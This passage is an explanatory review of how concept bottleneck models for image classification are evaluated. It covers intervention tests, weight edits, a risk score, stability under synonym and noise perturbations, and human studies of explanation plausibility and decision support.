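The 95th and 5th percentiles are poor values for "present" and "absent" when a concept is very rare or very common. If 1% of the training birds have a crest, the 95th percentile belongs to a bird without one, even if the unit ranks every photograph correctly. If 97% have a crest, the 5th percentile belongs to a crested bird. It is better to have people label some photographs, then use the unit's median score on those with the concept for "present" and its median on those without it for "absent". If the two medians are close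 together, the unit separates the two groups too poorly for corrections to mean much.

Shi and colleagues tried replacing all the concept scores for an image with yes-or-no labels and concluded that the labels could not adequately replace the learned scores. They also tried keeping the learned scores and adding a fixed amount to the scores of the concepts that were present. The amount was 0.5, 1 or 2 times the 90th percentile of the positive scores.

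The experiment included a useful control that shuffles the concepts among the units while keeping the number of positive labels per image the same. If shuffled corrections help as much as real ones, the improvement doesn't depend on which concept belongs to which unit.

### What a successful correction shows

Oikarinen and colleagues' model classified an ImageNet photograph of a strainer as a poke bonnet, a type of hat. They corrected the prediction to "strainer" by lowering the score of the unit "a hat" from 2.70 to 0.

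If lowering the "hat" score changes the prediction, the classifier used that unit, and the unit's value decided this prediction. The change doesn't show that the unit detects hats, because lowering the score would have had the same effect if the unit responded to round objects with a rim. With a linear classifier, the effect can be calculated without the experiment, because each class score changes by that class's weight for the concept times the change in the concept score.

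Tests that switch off many units at once have the same limitation. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, the researchers set all bird concepts to zero in a model that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. They expected its accuracy to drop and report that their interventions succeeded. A drop confirms that the classifier needs those units, but it would also occur if the units responded to something else that separates the two groups.

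Kumar and Ahuja also object to tests that delete concepts, because setting a value to zero may fail to remove the concept or may alter others. In a CBM, a user may mark the crest as absent but leave another unit, such as "long feathers on the head", at a high score. The classifier then receives a combination that no real bird would produce.

*Measuring What Matters* distinguishes correcting a concept's score from editing the image so that the concept appears or disappears. Changing the score tests how the classifier uses it, while editing the image tests whether the unit that produces the score responds to the concept. A developer who wants to claim that the model recognises cardinals by their crests needs both results.

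Neither test shows what would happen if the concept changed in the world. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling is strongly correlated with arthritis but doesn't cause it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can improve its prediction, but treating the swelling wouldn't cure the arthritis. Espinosa Zarlenga also trained a leaky model to respond well to corrections, so responding well doesn't rule out leakage.

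### Correcting the classifier's weights

If the concept scores look right but the prediction is wrong, the developer can change the weights instead, which affects every later image. In one case, the label-free CBM classified a hamper as a shopping basket. Oikarinen and colleagues chose the concept "made of rope or string", raised its weight for the hamper and lowered it for the shopping basket by the same amount,

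Δw = (lead of the wrong class + margin) / (2 × concept score).

If the shopping basket leads by 1.0, the concept's score is 3, and the developer wants a margin of 0.5, the change is 1.5/6 = 0.25.

Five edits of this kind corrected 38 predictions on ImageNet's validation images and made 17 correct predictions wrong. Accuracy rose from 71.98% to 72.02% overall, and by 4.2 percentage points on the ten classes involved. Oikarinen and colleagues apparently used the same images to find helpful edits and to measure the gain, so the gain may be smaller on new images.

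Weight edits can also compensate for a faulty unit without repairing it. If the unit named "made of rope or string" actually responded to wicker, editing its weight could still improve predictions for hampers, but the unit's name would make the new rule look more sensible than it was.

### The intervention-risk score

*CBM-Bench* includes a single number for how risky it is to rely on corrections. Alshami and colleagues define it as

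risk = CTL + (1 − EPG) + (1 − purity).

CTL is the class information that leaks through the scores, and EPG is the share of the heat map that falls on the right region. Purity is low when several units track the same concept. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the total ranges from 0 to 3, and lower is better. Models with graded scores tended to be more accurate but riskier than those with yes-or-no scores.

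Alshami and colleagues call the score a heuristic and recommend reporting its terms as well. They justify the equal weights as a transparent default for terms on a common scale, and suggest that developers with other priorities fix their own weights before testing. But a common scale doesn't make the terms equally important. Suppose two models have the same purity, but the first has no leakage and an EPG of 30%, while the second has a CTL of 0.30 and an EPG of 60%. Their risk scores are identical, although a user's correction would overwrite much more hidden information in the second model.

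The risk also depends on the heat-map method. For the standard CBM on CUB, switching from Grad-CAM to Guided Grad-CAM lowers it by 0.37 without any change to the model. The formula also doesn't include any intervention results. A developer can test whether corrections help by correcting some concepts on labelled images and counting how many predictions improve and how many get worse.

### Stability under small changes

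An explanation is hard to trust if it changes when someone replaces a word in the concept list with a synonym. Lai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Vision-Language Interpretation via Concept Bottleneck Models*, make stability part of their definition of faithfulness. They start from an ordinary label-free CBM and train a new concept layer to meet four conditions on every image:

- The highest-scoring concepts largely match those of the original label-free CBM.
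- They stay largely the same when small disturbances are added to the concept scores.
- The class probabilities stay close to those of the original label-free CBM.
- They also stay close when the concept scores are slightly disturbed.

Each condition has its own tolerance, but the definition reports only the smallest, which is too generous. If the predictions stay within 0.1 of the original model's but move by up to 0.3 under disturbance, the reported tolerance is 0.1.

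The researchers disturb the model in three ways: they use GPT-3 to replace 5% or 10% of the words in the concept list with synonyms, add slight noise to CLIP's text embeddings, or add slight noise to the image pixels. They measure the change in the concept scores as ‖c₁ − c₂‖ / ‖c₁‖, where c₁ and c₂ are the scores before and after the disturbance. They measure the change in the class scores the same way. The table gives the results on CUB.

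| Disturbance | Concept scores: label-free CBM / new model | Class scores: label-free CBM / new model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% synonyms | 12.6% / 1.1% | 18.5% / 0.2% |
| 10% synonyms | 23.2% / 1.2% | 34.1% / 0.2% |
| Noise in text embeddings | 14.3% / 1.1% | 17.3% / 0.2% |
| Noise in pixels | 17.1% / 1.0% | 22.3% / 0.2% |
| 10% synonyms and both kinds of noise | 19.5% / 2.2% | 35.4% / 4.5% |

The label-free CBM's accuracy fell only from 74.2% with no disturbances to 73.7% with all three. A developer who tracks only accuracy would therefore miss large changes in the explanations.

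Some of the measured instability may come from retraining the model. The finished label-free CBM doesn't contain CLIP's text encoder, so replacing a word with a synonym can affect it only if someone retrains the concept layer, which starts from random weights. Surprisingly, barely visible pixel noise changes the concept scores more than replacing 5% of the words does. Retraining the model without any disturbance would show how much of the change comes from training alone.

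None of the four conditions involves the true concepts or the network that supplied the backbone. If the original "crest" unit responds to beaks, the new model can satisfy all four conditions by responding to beaks more consistently. Lai and colleagues show that their explanations are more repeatable, which is useful, but they don't show that the explanations are more correct.

### Whether people find the explanations reasonable

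*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) separates how well people understand an explanation from how well it reflects the model's mechanism. "Crest and red belly" is a plausible explanation for "cardinal" even if the concept units respond to something else. If a model recognised cardinals by the bird feeders in the photographs, an auditor would need to know that, even though the explanation would seem unreasonable.

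Oikarinen and colleagues ran two studies with workers on Mechanical Turk. In the first, three workers judged each of the 4,505 concept units in the ImageNet model by rating, from 1 to 5, how well the concept's name described the ten images that scored highest on it. The concept units averaged 3.91, compared with 3.65 for neurons in the original ResNet-50 with names assigned by CLIP-Dissect. Four of the researchers repeated the test on a smaller sample without knowing which model each neuron came from. Their ratings were lower, averaging 3.66 for the concept units and 3.30 for the ResNet-50 neurons.

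The human ratings are direct evidence that many names fit the top images. They can't show how a unit behaves on other images, or whether a unit whose top images show hats responds to the hat or to the person wearing it.

In the other study, workers chose the more reasonable of two explanations for the same prediction. They saw only the names of the five concepts with the largest contributions, limited to concepts whose score and weight were both positive. Each comparison used 350 images that all the models had classified correctly, with three workers per image. Workers preferred the label-free CBM's explanation in 64.2% of ratings against the standard ResNet-50 and in 65.2% against a version with a sparse final layer. After the researchers removed everyone who had given an inconsistent answer, the figures rose to 74.4% and 78.8%.

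Workers had almost no preference between the label-free CBM and the version without the sparsity penalty, whose top five concepts explain far less of each decision. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the workers couldn't see this difference. People can evidently find an explanation just as reasonable when it leaves out nearly all of what produced the prediction.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) instead measured whether CBMs help people make better decisions. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people judged which of two species a sparrow belonged to. Each person classified ten items and rated their confidence, without learning which answers were right. The model was right on eight of the ten.

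The researchers randomly assigned participants to four kinds of support. The models used six yes-or-no concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows.

| Support | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that participants could change | 83% | 83% |

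All three kinds of support significantly improved accuracy on emails, but only the two that included concepts did so on sparrows. In both studies, people who saw concepts were not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw only the label. Seeing the concepts helped most clearly on emails that the model got wrong. People who could see the concepts but not change them were right on 68% of these emails, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

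Participants mostly used corrections as intended. For sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones, and were more accurate on items where they changed something (88%) than on items where they changed nothing (79%). For emails, where judging a concept such as time pressure is more subjective than seeing a stripe, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones, and accuracy was about the same with or without changes.

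About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Without them, accuracy on sparrows was 86%, significantly higher than the 79% with only the label. The rest may have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap, since the same exclusion made no difference for emails.

After the task, participants who had received support answered eight questions about their trust in the model. Overall trust didn't differ significantly between the kinds of support. In both studies, however, compared with people who saw only the label, those who had actually changed concepts were less convinced that the system could outperform a novice. That may be a sensible reaction to discovering its mistakes.

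The study's conditions were more favourable than a label-free CBM would offer. The units learned from human labels, each concept was either on or off, and the researchers picked sparrow photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible. Participants could spot a wrong "striped chest" value by looking at the chest, but they could not tell when a correct value was based on the bird's head instead.
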